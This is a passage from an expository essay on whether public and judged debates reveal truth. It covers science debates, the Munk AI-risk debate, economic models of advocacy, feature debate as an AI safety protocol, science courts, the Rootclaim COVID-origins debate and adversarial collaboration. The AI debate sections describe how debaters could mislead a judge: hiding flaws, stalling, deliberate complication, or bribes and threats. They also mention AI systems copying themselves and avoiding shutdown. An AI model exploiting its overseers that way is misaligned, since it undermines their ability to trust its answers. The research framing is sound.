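Scientists invited to debate thus have to guess what will happen if they refuse. If a reply would undo half of the damage, refusing is better only if it has more than an even chance of stopping the event. This assumes that the audience would be the same either way, which Gorski doubts. In his experience, when no scientist takes part, these events attract almost exclusively people who already agree with the speaker, though he admits that he has no data on this. If he is right, a scientist who accepts also helps to bring in undecided listeners, and refusing makes sense even when the event is likely to go ahead.

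Grimes had good reason to think that Wakefield would appear whether or not Grimes did, so on this reasoning he was right to go. His effort failed because the station cut his criticisms. In the experiments, the audience always received the whole reply. To ensure that a broadcast audience does too, scientists would have to insist on a live broadcast or get control over the editing.

Varshavski's performance and a second look at the research softened Gorski's opposition to these debates, though he still thinks they are usually a bad idea and wouldn't take part himself. Gorski thinks Varshavski may have reached less committed viewers, even though the woman opposite him didn't seem persuaded.

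Even if scientists should sometimes accept invitations to debate, that doesn't make debate a good way to settle a question. Schmid and Betsch measured the audience's attitudes and intentions immediately after the exchange. They already knew which side had the evidence and were studying how to defend it, whereas people trying to settle a question don't yet know which side that is.

Another reply is that scientists can't object to debate as such, because they debate all the time. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued in 2021 that researchers should let the public watch their messy disagreements and learn that science corrects itself. Gorski thinks this is naive when opponents only want to spread doubt. Grimes accepts that debate guided by evidence is essential to science, but says it requires participants to inquire honestly. Thorp's argument supports open disagreement, which scientists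 can have in published comments and replies as well as on a stage, but it doesn't show that an audience should vote on the result.

### Public debates about AI risk

Most experts agree about vaccines and evolution, but they are much more divided about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on AI. It would be hard to argue that giving each side two speakers lent a fringe view undeserved respect.

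Before Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates reported a swing of three percentage points against the motion and named the side opposing it the winner, although about 64% of voters still agreed with the motion.

Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't measure how many people changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 10% of each side had switched. The share in favour would have gone from 67% to 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 33, or 63.6%. The swing would have been just over three points against the motion, even though 10% of the audience had changed their minds and the two teams had been equally persuasive. Whichever side starts with the majority has more people to lose, so judging by the swing gives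 the minority side an advantage.

The voting system also broke down at the end, so the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. Nobody knows whether the people who replied were typical of the audience, and if they weren't, that alone could easily account for a difference of three points.

The motion made the result even harder to interpret, because LeCun and Mitchell rejected it for different reasons. LeCun thought that AI more intelligent than humans was possible but that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought that such systems were a long way off. Someone could accept one reason and reject the other, but a yes-or-no vote counted them together, so it couldn't show which argument had persuaded anyone.

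Conjecture, an AI safety company, nevertheless made a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, preferably in live discussions streamed on YouTube or Twitch. Conjecture believed that public debate spreads truth by filtering out weak arguments, and that it forces people to stay coherent over time or change their beliefs when they meet new evidence. If too many people applied, it would generally favour those with more reach or prominence.

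One reader of the announcement strongly disagreed and wrote that public debates "very rarely converge towards truth". The reader argued that many things sound good in a debate but fail under careful analysis, and that speakers are under pressure to say whatever looks good to the audience. The reader suggested four alternatives: private discussions between experts with a public summary, panels, talks with questions from the audience, and adversarial collaborations, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side.

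The evidence from tournaments casts some doubt on Conjecture's claim about coherence. An hour of opposing arguments barely changed what the debaters believed about the facts. Martin also found that debaters on polarised issues already have very coherent positions, with their scientific, political and ethical arguments all supporting the same conclusion, which he takes as a sign of commitment to a side. Choosing speakers for their reach probably doesn't help either, since famous people have more to lose by admitting a mistake in front of a large audience.

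Conjecture has a better case for debate when nobody needs to win, because some of the benefits don't depend on a vote. According to *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, the company had earlier hosted conversations between people in the field to bring out their positions and find the points their disagreements depended on. It hoped that knowing each other's views would help them coordinate. Martin also sees considerable value in public debates between scientists, because they force people to discuss issues that journals and scientific meetings seldom deal with adequately.

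## Why competing advocates might reveal the truth

The main argument for debate is that someone with a motive to find faults will bring out evidence that a lone advocate would hide. In the example of the missing schools, the research team gains nothing by mentioning that its average leaves out two schools, but an opponent who wants the team to lose gains a great deal. Neither side has to be honest or open-minded for this to work, so the argument could hold even if debating makes people more biased. It does depend on other conditions, and economists and AI researchers have built models that help identify them.

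### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people have good grounds for trusting a belief, however certain they feel, only if everyone is free to attack it and nobody has managed to refute it. Even Newton's physics, he wrote, would deserve less confidence if people weren't allowed to question it.

Mill wanted people to hear objections from opponents who believe them, because a teacher who presents objections only to refute them won't make them as strong as they could be. If no such opponent exists, he thought people should imagine one. He pointed out that even the Catholic Church listens to a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint. He also thought that each side often has part of the truth, a possibility that a yes-or-no motion leaves out.

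Mill did not expect an argument to convert the people having it. He admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and said that the people who benefit are the calmer bystanders who hear both sides. The judge of a formal debate is in a similar position. But Mill's bystanders have no deadline and don't have to reach a verdict, and new critics can join the discussion at any time, as they can in journals.

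### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to overlook evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it looks like a serious defect if reasoning exists to help individuals find the truth. But the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), suggest that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate other people's attempts to persuade them. Speakers are biased because counterarguments are of little use to them when they want to convince someone, while listeners have reason to be more careful because they risk being misled.

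Some of the studies they review support the idea that a second person finds faults the first would miss. People who had to defend an opinion to an experimenter generally failed to anticipate objections to it. In another experiment, every participant quickly found counterarguments to a claim that was not their own. Nearly all the mock jurors in a third study could argue against a verdict that differed from theirs.

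The most striking evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Stafford's review of *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), a later book by Mercier and Sperber, describes a version with four cards showing E, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, since only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 2, which can't break the rule because any letter is allowed behind an even number.

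About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but Mercier and Sperber report a success rate of 80% when people worked in groups. A group is more likely to include somebody who can solve it alone, but this doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference, since a group of five has only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including such a person. Some groups must have worked out the answer together, and Mercier and Sperber say this often happens in experiments on group reasoning.

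They also consider two other explanations. The groups might simply have followed their cleverest member, but transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong. People might also try harder in groups, but groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow, and paying people to solve the puzzle doesn't help much.

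These results apply to problems where anyone can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. Groups have had mixed results on other tasks. The people in the card experiments could change sides as soon as they saw their mistake, which formal debaters can't do. Discussion also helps only if people disagree. When the members of a group already share an opinion, they each add arguments for it that nobody challenges, and they all become more confident.

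Critics of the theory point out that people also give reasons to show which group they belong to. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that people can show this in other ways, for example by wearing a political badge, so this use of reasons may not have influenced how reasoning evolved. But they accept that showing group membership can sometimes be a speaker's main goal. This matters for debate because an audience that treats arguments as signs of loyalty won't evaluate them as carefully as the groups evaluated the card puzzle. The case for debate doesn't need the evolutionary theory, as long as people find faults in other people's arguments more easily than in their own.

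### Facts that people can hide but not forge

Economists have modeled how interested parties try to influence a decision maker. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume that the parties can withhold facts but can't forge them, and ask when competition between them brings out all the relevant facts.

A shrewd, well-informed decision-maker may not need competing advocates. Suppose a safety test scores a product from 1 to 10, and the seller can either show the certificate or say nothing. A seller with a 10 would show the certificate, so a shrewd buyer takes silence to mean 9 or less. But then a seller with a 9 would show it too, and so on down the scale until silence means a 1. This works only if the buyer knows about the test. A reader who doesn't know that the school programme covered twenty schools can't treat silence about two of them as an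 admission.

A naive judge accepts the evidence at face value without asking what is missing. Competition protects such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general. Interests are sufficiently opposed when, for every wrong decision the judge might make, at least one party would prefer the right one. That party can get the right decision by revealing everything, so no one can hold the judge to a wrong decision by hiding facts.

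In the schools example, each side has a reason to produce the evidence that the other leaves out. If the team presents only eighteen schools, a naive judge sees a gain of 5 points. The opponent prefers the true figure of zero and can establish it by producing the other two schools. If the judge instead sees only those two, whose pupils averaged 155 against 200 for pupils outside the programme, the judge would conclude that the programme lowered scores by 45 points. The team would then want to produce the other eighteen.

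Rivalry alone does not ensure that advocates will reveal the truth. If two companies sell competing drugs of the same type and both drugs have the same side effect, neither company gains by mentioning it. They could debate for weeks without the judge hearing about it.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In that model, the parties already have the facts, but usually somebody has to work to find them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compare one neutral investigator with two advocates when the decision-maker can reward them only according to the final decision.

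Suppose a committee can expand a programme, close it or leave it alone, and there may be evidence for expansion, for closure or for both. If an investigator finds evidence for both, the two cancel out and the committee leaves the programme alone, as it would if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for this outcome would reward an investigator who hadn't looked, so the committee pays only when the evidence leads to a change. But then an investigator who has found evidence for one side will lose the payment by also finding evidence for the other.

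For example, suppose each search takes effort worth 1 unit of pay and has a 25% chance of success. An investigator who searches on only one side has a 25% chance of being paid. Searching on both sides raises that chance to 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, because the investigator is paid only for finding evidence on exactly one side. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 8 units to make it worthwhile. The committee then expects to pay 0.375 × 8, or 3 units. If the committee uses two advocates instead, each wins with a probability of 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75%, so a payment of about 5.3 units for winning is enough to make each of them search. The committee then expects to pay 2 units in total, which exactly covers their effort.

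The advocates are cheaper because neither loses anything by searching thoroughly for evidence on their own side. This advantage holds only if the committee cannot pay for evidence directly. AI debate normally has the same restriction, since the judge's verdict determines the training reward. *Advocates* left open the question of who should do the job. *Partisan Advocates*, which also considers payments for information, finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

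An advocate still has a reason to hide any evidence that helps the other side. Two advocates may collect more evidence than one investigator but present it less fairly, and the judge has to allow for this.

### How the rules affect the judge's mistakes

A judge may not have time to hear all the evidence the advocates have found. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who can hear only two arguments about a question that depends on five equally important points. In one example, two friends disagree about which of two television channels, A or B, is better, and a third person will decide. An expert has written a report for each weekday that names the better channel for that day. Both friends know all five reports, but each may show only reports that favour their own channel. The right answer is the channel that is better on at least three days.

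The five reports have 32 possible combinations. A listener who heard nothing and always chose A would be wrong in 16 of them. If only A's friend speaks, and any two reports favoring A are enough to win, the listener makes 10 mistakes, one for each way that A can be better on exactly two days. A stricter rule cuts the mistakes to 4. Under this rule, A's friend wins only by showing two favorable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or favorable reports from both Thursday and Friday. The friend can always do this when A is better on at least three days, so the listener is wrong only when A is better on exactly two days and those days form one of the four winning pairs.

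When there are two speakers, the advocate for A presents one report and the advocate for B responds with another. Under the best rule, B's advocate wins only by responding with particular reports.

| Report that A's friend shows | Answers that win for B's friend |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

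Suppose A is better on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. If A's friend shows Monday's report, B's friend can answer only with Tuesday's, but A was better on Tuesday too, so A rightly wins. The same move lets A win wrongly when it is better only on Monday and Tuesday. A also wins wrongly when it is better only on Wednesday and Thursday. A wrongly loses when it is better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because B's friend has a winning answer to each of those reports. The listener chooses correctly in the other 29 of the 32 possible cases.

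Under this rule, A wins if A's friend shows Monday's report and B's friend answers with Thursday's, even though all five reports are equally good evidence. The listener learns from the choice of Thursday's report, because B's friend would have shown Tuesday's if it had favoured B. People seem to reason similarly. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how best to answer Tuesday's report, about 69% chose Wednesday's over Thursday's.

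Adding an opponent reduces the mistakes only from 4 to 3, and with less carefully designed rules, debate does worse than a single speaker. If both friends must choose their reports at the same time, even the best rule leaves 5 mistakes. Another simple rule, which divides the days into two groups and requires B's friend to answer with a report from the same group, leads to 7. Glazer and Rubinstein think real debates are likely to use simple rules of this kind, because people have to be able to state them in ordinary language.

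A different change removes all the mistakes. A's friend names three days on which A is supposedly better, without showing any reports, and B's friend wins only by showing that one of the three is false. B's friend can always do this when the claim is false and never when it is true, yet the listener never has to look at more than one report. An opponent is far more useful here than in the exchange of single reports, because A's friend can make a large claim that one fact would refute. The claim that an average includes all twenty schools is similar, since one missing school would refute it.

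### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, developed a similar model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number that depends on some of these features, such as the probability that a statement is true. Both debaters know every feature. They give their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The debaters never lie about a feature, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

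The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start and uses the revealed features to estimate the answer. A debater's score is the distance from the opponent's answer to this estimate, minus the distance from the debater's own answer to it, so the two scores sum to zero. Both debaters try to predict the judge's final estimate, so the debate rewards true answers only if that estimate is correct.

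This is certain to happen if the answer depends on at most N features, since either debater alone can then reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge may believe the answer is 0 when it is 1.

Debate fails on some questions because one side has more to prove. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven conditions all hold, the judge thinks each one very unlikely, and each debater can reveal only ten features. An honest debater defending the claim can establish ten conditions, but the judge will still expect the eleventh to fail. The other debater wins by talking about irrelevant features.

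Other questions stay open until the last fact is known. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who knows the position of every switch except one still can't tell which answer is more likely. Both debaters do best by answering "one half", although the true answer is 0 or 1. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be off, each one that turns out to be on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, which gives the last speaker a large advantage.

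A debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem that has a solution. The opponent must then use a turn to reveal the solution, or several turns if it has several parts. The Gish gallop relies on the same difference in effort between raising a problem and answering it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This test would detect the judge who keeps switching sides. But it would miss the failure with eleven conditions, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a debate works.

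Debates are easier to judge when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against an answer. The strengths of the facts then add up when measured as logarithms of the odds. Each debater shows their strongest facts first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's remaining error depends on the evidence that the two sides have not yet shown, so a short debate can lead the judge to favour a few strong facts over many weaker ones. Suppose the judge starts undecided, one side has facts of strength 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has facts of strength 3 and 2. The first side has the better case, by 7 to 5, but after two rounds the judge has seen 4 against 5 and favours the other side. The sides are level after three rounds, and the first side leads only after four.

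A debate can also get close to the truth early if a few features matter much more than the rest. In one version, each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and a debater reveals only one binary digit of a feature at a time. After 16 rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of the limit on how far the answer can vary, and after 100 rounds it is less than a thousandth of that limit.

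In feature debate, the honest debater can't assert that all eleven conditions hold and challenge the opponent to name one that fails. A claim of this kind removed all the mistakes in the television example, and here it would let a single check settle the question. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to debate's success, and the original proposal for AI debate relies on them.

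### What the models assume

In all of these models, the judge can trust or check each piece of evidence, and advocates can hide facts but not invent them. When advocates can lie with little risk and nobody can check their claims, as in a debate on stage, they may give the judge contradictory stories.

The debaters' interests must also conflict on the point that matters. A rule that lets only one side win helps ensure this. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters can earn a reward when both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in the other's answer.

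The models also assume that the debaters have comparable abilities. In feature debate and the television example, both sides know all the facts and choose their best moves. Kovařík and Carey expect a stronger debater to win sometimes even when the question favours the weaker one. A losing debater might complicate the argument on purpose, as losing players do in the board game Go.

Finally, the judge has to draw sound conclusions, although some models require more of the judge than others. The naive judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model only has to decide correctly after seeing all the facts. In the television example, the listener must also notice what an answer implies about the reports that B's friend didn't show. The judge in feature debate starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly. Kovařík and Carey note that with a biased judge, the worst cases might become normal.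 A debater might also win through bribes or threats, which only need to be believable.

A judge with limited attention may be worse off with more advocates. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models companies competing for buyers' attention and finds that competition can leave buyers knowing less, because the companies give them more information than they can take in.

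## Judged debates, science courts and adversarial collaboration

A live debate gives opponents little time to check each other's claims and often leaves the verdict to laypeople. A science court or a well-funded private debate keeps the opponents but can allow weeks of written preparation and pay scientists to judge. Adversarial collaboration also keeps the opponents but leaves less for a judge to decide.

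### The science court

Public decisions often depend on technical questions that scientists haven't settled. In 1967 the American scientist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to rule on such questions. The press later called it a science court. Governments already had advisory committees, but Kantrowitz complained that their members often had preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public.

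*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the history of the proposal. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from its moral and political parts. A court might rule on how likely a type of reactor is to leak, for example, but not on whether the risk is worth taking. He also wanted different people to argue and to judge, because he thought that advocates can't be objective about their own case. The bias that Schwardmann and colleagues found in tournament debaters supports this view. The court would also publish its findings, so that others could use them and hold the judges to account.

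In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination between the advocates. He also asked for a standing group of distinguished scientists who would devote themselves to judging. They would come from fields close to the one in dispute, since specialists in that field would probably have made up their minds already. A fluent speaker should find it harder to mislead such judges than to mislead a lay audience.

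In 1976, President Ford's White House set up a task force chaired by Kantrowitz. It suggested that interested groups apply to argue each side and that the court choose among them much as a government chooses contractors. The court's final opinion would list the statements both sides accepted, give findings on the disputed ones, and name the points that lacked enough evidence for a finding. In the example of the missing schools, it might record that both sides agree on twenty schools, find that the average covers only eighteen, and decline to rule on why the other two dropped out. A vote on a yes-or-no motion can't separate these points. According to James Martin's *The Proposed Science Court* (1977), a finding would hold only until new evidence arose.

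More than 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter already involves political and moral values, so a court can't begin with the facts alone. Others said that adversarial procedure rewards winning rather than finding the truth. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the choice of judges, because anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably formed a firm view of it. Some feared that the public would treat the rulings as final and overlook their caveats, or that scientists with minority views would lose their funding. The most hostile critics compared the court to the Church's censorship of Galileo.

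Zeynep Pamuk, who has revived the science court in a different form, shares some of these doubts. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she says that people can't debate the science apart from the policy it will serve, and calls Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist. If the court also has to consider the policy, its judges need more than scientific expertise, which weakens the case for letting scientists decide.

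Nobody found out which critics of the science court were right. By January 1977, twenty-eight scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run, and both candidates in the 1976 presidential election had supported the principle. The new governor of Minnesota then suggested a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed to hold the court, and by the spring of 1978 the plan had stalled. Supporters blamed the timing, since the dispute was far advanced when the governor stepped in, while critics took the failure as proof that the idea would never work.

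Kantrowitz pointed to two successes. He said the mere threat of a science court had brought doctors together to discuss routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Some universities later held small versions. But President Carter's administration let the national trial lapse, and Kantrowitz concluded that neither politicians nor scientists wanted an institution they might not be able to control. Jurs's account suggests that voluntary courts are generally hard to convene, because both sides must consent and a side that expects to lose has little reason to do so.

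### The Rootclaim debate

Money can persuade people to take part. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with Bayesian reasoning, which involves estimating how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over another and combining the estimates into a probability. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions. If there was no better test, the two sides would settle the bet by debating before judges they had agreed on. One of Rootclaim's conclusions was that the virus that causes COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared.

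Peter Miller took the bet. He described himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer. He had never debated before and was risking a large part of his savings. He argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at a Wuhan market that sold live wildlife. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, describes the debate at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

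The debaters chose two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate lasted about fifteen hours over three sessions, which covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. Biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. Both sides shared their slides ten days before each session and answered the judges' written questions before they met.

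With this much time, the debaters could follow a point through several replies. Wilf mentioned a Mr Chen, who had no known link to the market and had reportedly fallen ill on 8 December 2019, three days before the first confirmed market case, a vendor. Miller answered that Chen had gone to hospital on that date with dental trouble and caught the virus there a week later. Wilf replied that this story rested on an anonymous interview. He added that even if it was true, nobody had connected Chen to the market, so whoever infected him might have fallen ill before the vendor did.

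Miller also argued more generally against an earlier start. Cases doubled about every 3.5 days, so an outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have doubled eight more times and been 256 times as large. Hospital admissions and deaths in January did not fit such a large outbreak. Wilf suggested that the virus had spread more slowly at first. In a one-evening debate, the audience would probably have heard about Chen and perhaps one answer.

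A judge could check one argument in the genetic session almost by logic. Two early strains of the virus differ by two mutations. Deigin pointed to samples with only one of them, which suggested that one strain had turned into the other while spreading among people. That would count against Miller's view that each strain had jumped separately from an animal. Miller replied that these samples were errors produced by software that filled unread parts of a genome with a best guess. The databases held samples with only the first mutation and samples with only the second, but a single line of descent can pass through only one of these stages. At least some of the samples therefore had to be errors, and Miller traced both kinds to the same program.

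Both judges separately decided for Miller. Van Treuren explained his decision in about 10,000 words and Stansifer in about 30,000. Each included a Bayesian calculation, but neither relied on it much. Stansifer doubted that Bayesian calculations were an appropriate way to estimate the odds, and said he had tried one because it seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren also reasoned through the question informally and was relieved to get the same result. He thought that such calculations make reasoning easier to inspect but not more objective, because people use intuition to choose the data and the numbers.

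Wilf respected the judges but thought they had made a mistake about probabilities. Miller had said that an outbreak from the laboratory had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market, because about one resident in 10,000 worked there. Wilf's best evidence was a short insertion in the virus's genes that helps it infect human airways and that none of its known close relatives has. He said he could have put the odds against its evolving naturally at a million to one, but he claimed only 20 to 1 to allow for the chance that his reasoning was wrong. Taken alone and at face value, the two men's figures favour the market by 500 to 1. If Wilf had used a million instead of 20, they would favour the laboratory by 100 to 1.

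Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, wrote that judges who couldn't choose between the two sides had in effect averaged their numbers, which rewarded the more extreme side. The judges' own accounts don't support this, since they described the numbers as a supplement. Still, a debater who allows for error can lose to one who doesn't, unless the judge corrects for the difference. Miller made an even more extreme claim when he multiplied about twenty improbabilities to get odds of roughly 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ against a leak. Alexander called the slide with this calculation awful because the steps were not independent, though he suspected that Miller had partly meant it to tease Rootclaim.

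Wilf also thought that Miller's skill had outweighed the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument Wilf conceded that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Debates are often criticised for rewarding speaking skill, but much of Miller's advantage was knowledge of the evidence, which a debate ought to reward. Astral Codex Ten gives figures from two prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that are consistent with either explanation. Bettors at first gave the laboratory side a 70% chance of winning the debate, and moved strongly towards Miller as the recordings came out. A separate market on whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Its bettors may have thought Miller's debating was stronger than his case, or many of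 them may not have watched.

Alexander went from even odds to 90% in favour of an animal origin, and said he had learned more from the debate than he would have from fifteen hours of his own research. Wilf didn't change his mind, and Rootclaim published a new analysis that gave a leak an even higher probability than before. Alexander compared six estimates, from the debaters, the judges, himself and another viewer, and they spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Even the four people who had not taken a side differed by a factor of 50. They agreed on which explanation was more likely, but they still weighed the evidence differently after the debate.

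The argument continued after the verdict. A Chinese team reported what might be a genuine intermediate between the two strains, and the two sides disagreed about what it meant. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander answered dozens of objections from readers. One concerned a paper that supported two separate jumps from animals. The paper originally put the odds at 99 to 1, but they fell to 6 to 1 after somebody found an error in its code. Weissman, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still disputes Alexander's use of probabilities.

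Expert opinion outside the debate has mostly agreed with the judges. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) quotes a 27-member World Health Organization advisory group, which found in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggested an animal origin. But the group had not received much of the information it needed to assess whether the virus leaked from the laboratory, and the US government still says it did. So nobody can yet say whether the judges were right.

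Even if the right answer were known, this debate would be only one success or failure. Miller was better prepared and argued the side most virologists favour, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The two judges' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, because they watched the same debate and a persuasive argument that misled one could easily have misled the other. Miller had assumed independence when he guessed before the debate that a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time, and calculated that two judges would both go against him only 4% of the time. To learn how often such debates reach the truth, someone would have to run many of them on questions with known answers, preferably with the debaters swapping sides. Wilf offered Miller a rematch, but Miller declined.

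The case does show that a long debate with qualified judges is possible and can help an attentive viewer. Alexander gives most of the credit to the judges, and thinks good ones were available because many intelligent people had not yet made up their minds. Talbott's objection applies to a question like the shape of the Earth, on which a competent judge would already have decided. A planned debate on vaccines between Wilf and Steve Kirsch had been stuck for a year on the choice of judges.

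After losing, Wilf wanted to move from video to text. Rootclaim now proposes about a month of written debate in a shared document before any live session. Each side gets 48 hours to add its replies, and the judges then get 24 hours to comment. To stop either side from flooding the document, the word limit falls by 30% each round, from 10,000 to 7,000 to 4,900 and so on. This normally limits each side to about 33,000 words in total, however many rounds there are. References don't count towards the limit but must give the exact page, and the opponent must check that they support the claim. In the live session, nobody may introduce new information unless the other side agrees or the judges request it.

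These rules address the Gish gallop and the problem of sources that nobody can check on stage. They also depend heavily on a diligent opponent. The judges are told not to check sources themselves, so a misquoted study goes uncorrected if the opponent doesn't look it up. Alexander supported the move to text but doubted that it would have changed the result.

### Adversarial collaboration

In the science court and the Rootclaim debate, the opponents argue about existing evidence. Opponents can instead agree to collect new evidence and say in advance what it would mean. Psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman described rules for doing this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001).

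Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that many people who read about Linda, a woman with strong political convictions, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought people would stop making the mistake if researchers asked how many women out of a hundred fitted each description, in wording that made clear what "and" meant. Kahneman disagreed, and the two men designed experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter.

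Under their rules, each side should look for results that would change its mind at least a little, and say beforehand how it would interpret results it did not expect. The arbiter keeps a record so that nobody can later misremember a prediction. Both sides should also expect the first study to be inconclusive, and each may propose another, since people who dislike a result usually think of a better experiment afterwards. This expectation proved realistic, as the mistake appeared under some conditions and not others, and Hertwig and Kahneman ended the paper with different interpretations.

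Adversarial collaboration is meant to address the pressure on debaters to defend a side whatever the evidence. In the schools example, before seeing any scores, the team and its critic would agree on which schools to include and how large a gain would support the programme. The team could not then leave out two schools without breaking the agreement. Some AI debate protocols use part of this idea by having the debaters work together to resolve their disagreement.

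A much larger test compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part in this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a particular kind of integrated causal structure, and its supporters expect to find the relevant activity mainly at the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers, agreed on predictions with supporters of both theories and ran the experiments. It published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

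The researchers showed pictures of faces, objects and letters to 256 people for different lengths of time, and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture stayed visible, and that areas there would stay synchronised. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

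Some of each theory's predictions failed. Some activity at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture lasted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theory required. They found information about the pictures in the front of the brain, as workspace theory predicted, but less than the theory required, and the second burst was mostly absent.

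Supporters of each theory kept it and explained the failures in other ways. In 2023, after the team presented early results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised the experiments but argued that the predictions did not follow from the theory's core ideas, so confirming them would not support it. An agreement between two camps doesn't bind the rest of the field, and it can't settle whether a prediction tests a theory. But the collaboration did make it harder for either side to ignore contrary results, because both had publicly committed to their predictions.

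Some questions can't be settled by measurement for decades. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 11 people who were worried about the danger from AI and 11 who were sceptical of it. The worried participants were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were forecasters with good records on other subjects. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

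Their views hardly moved. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two estimates fell from 250 to about 170. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point.

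The exercise did more to identify where the two groups disagreed than to bring them closer together. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%, so much of the dispute was about how soon the danger would come and how severe it would be. The Munk debate on AI could not have shown this, because it used a single motion about an existential threat. The exercise's participants had two months to talk and no incentive to win, so the pressure of debating on stage can't explain why they failed to agree.

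### A written exchange about climate science

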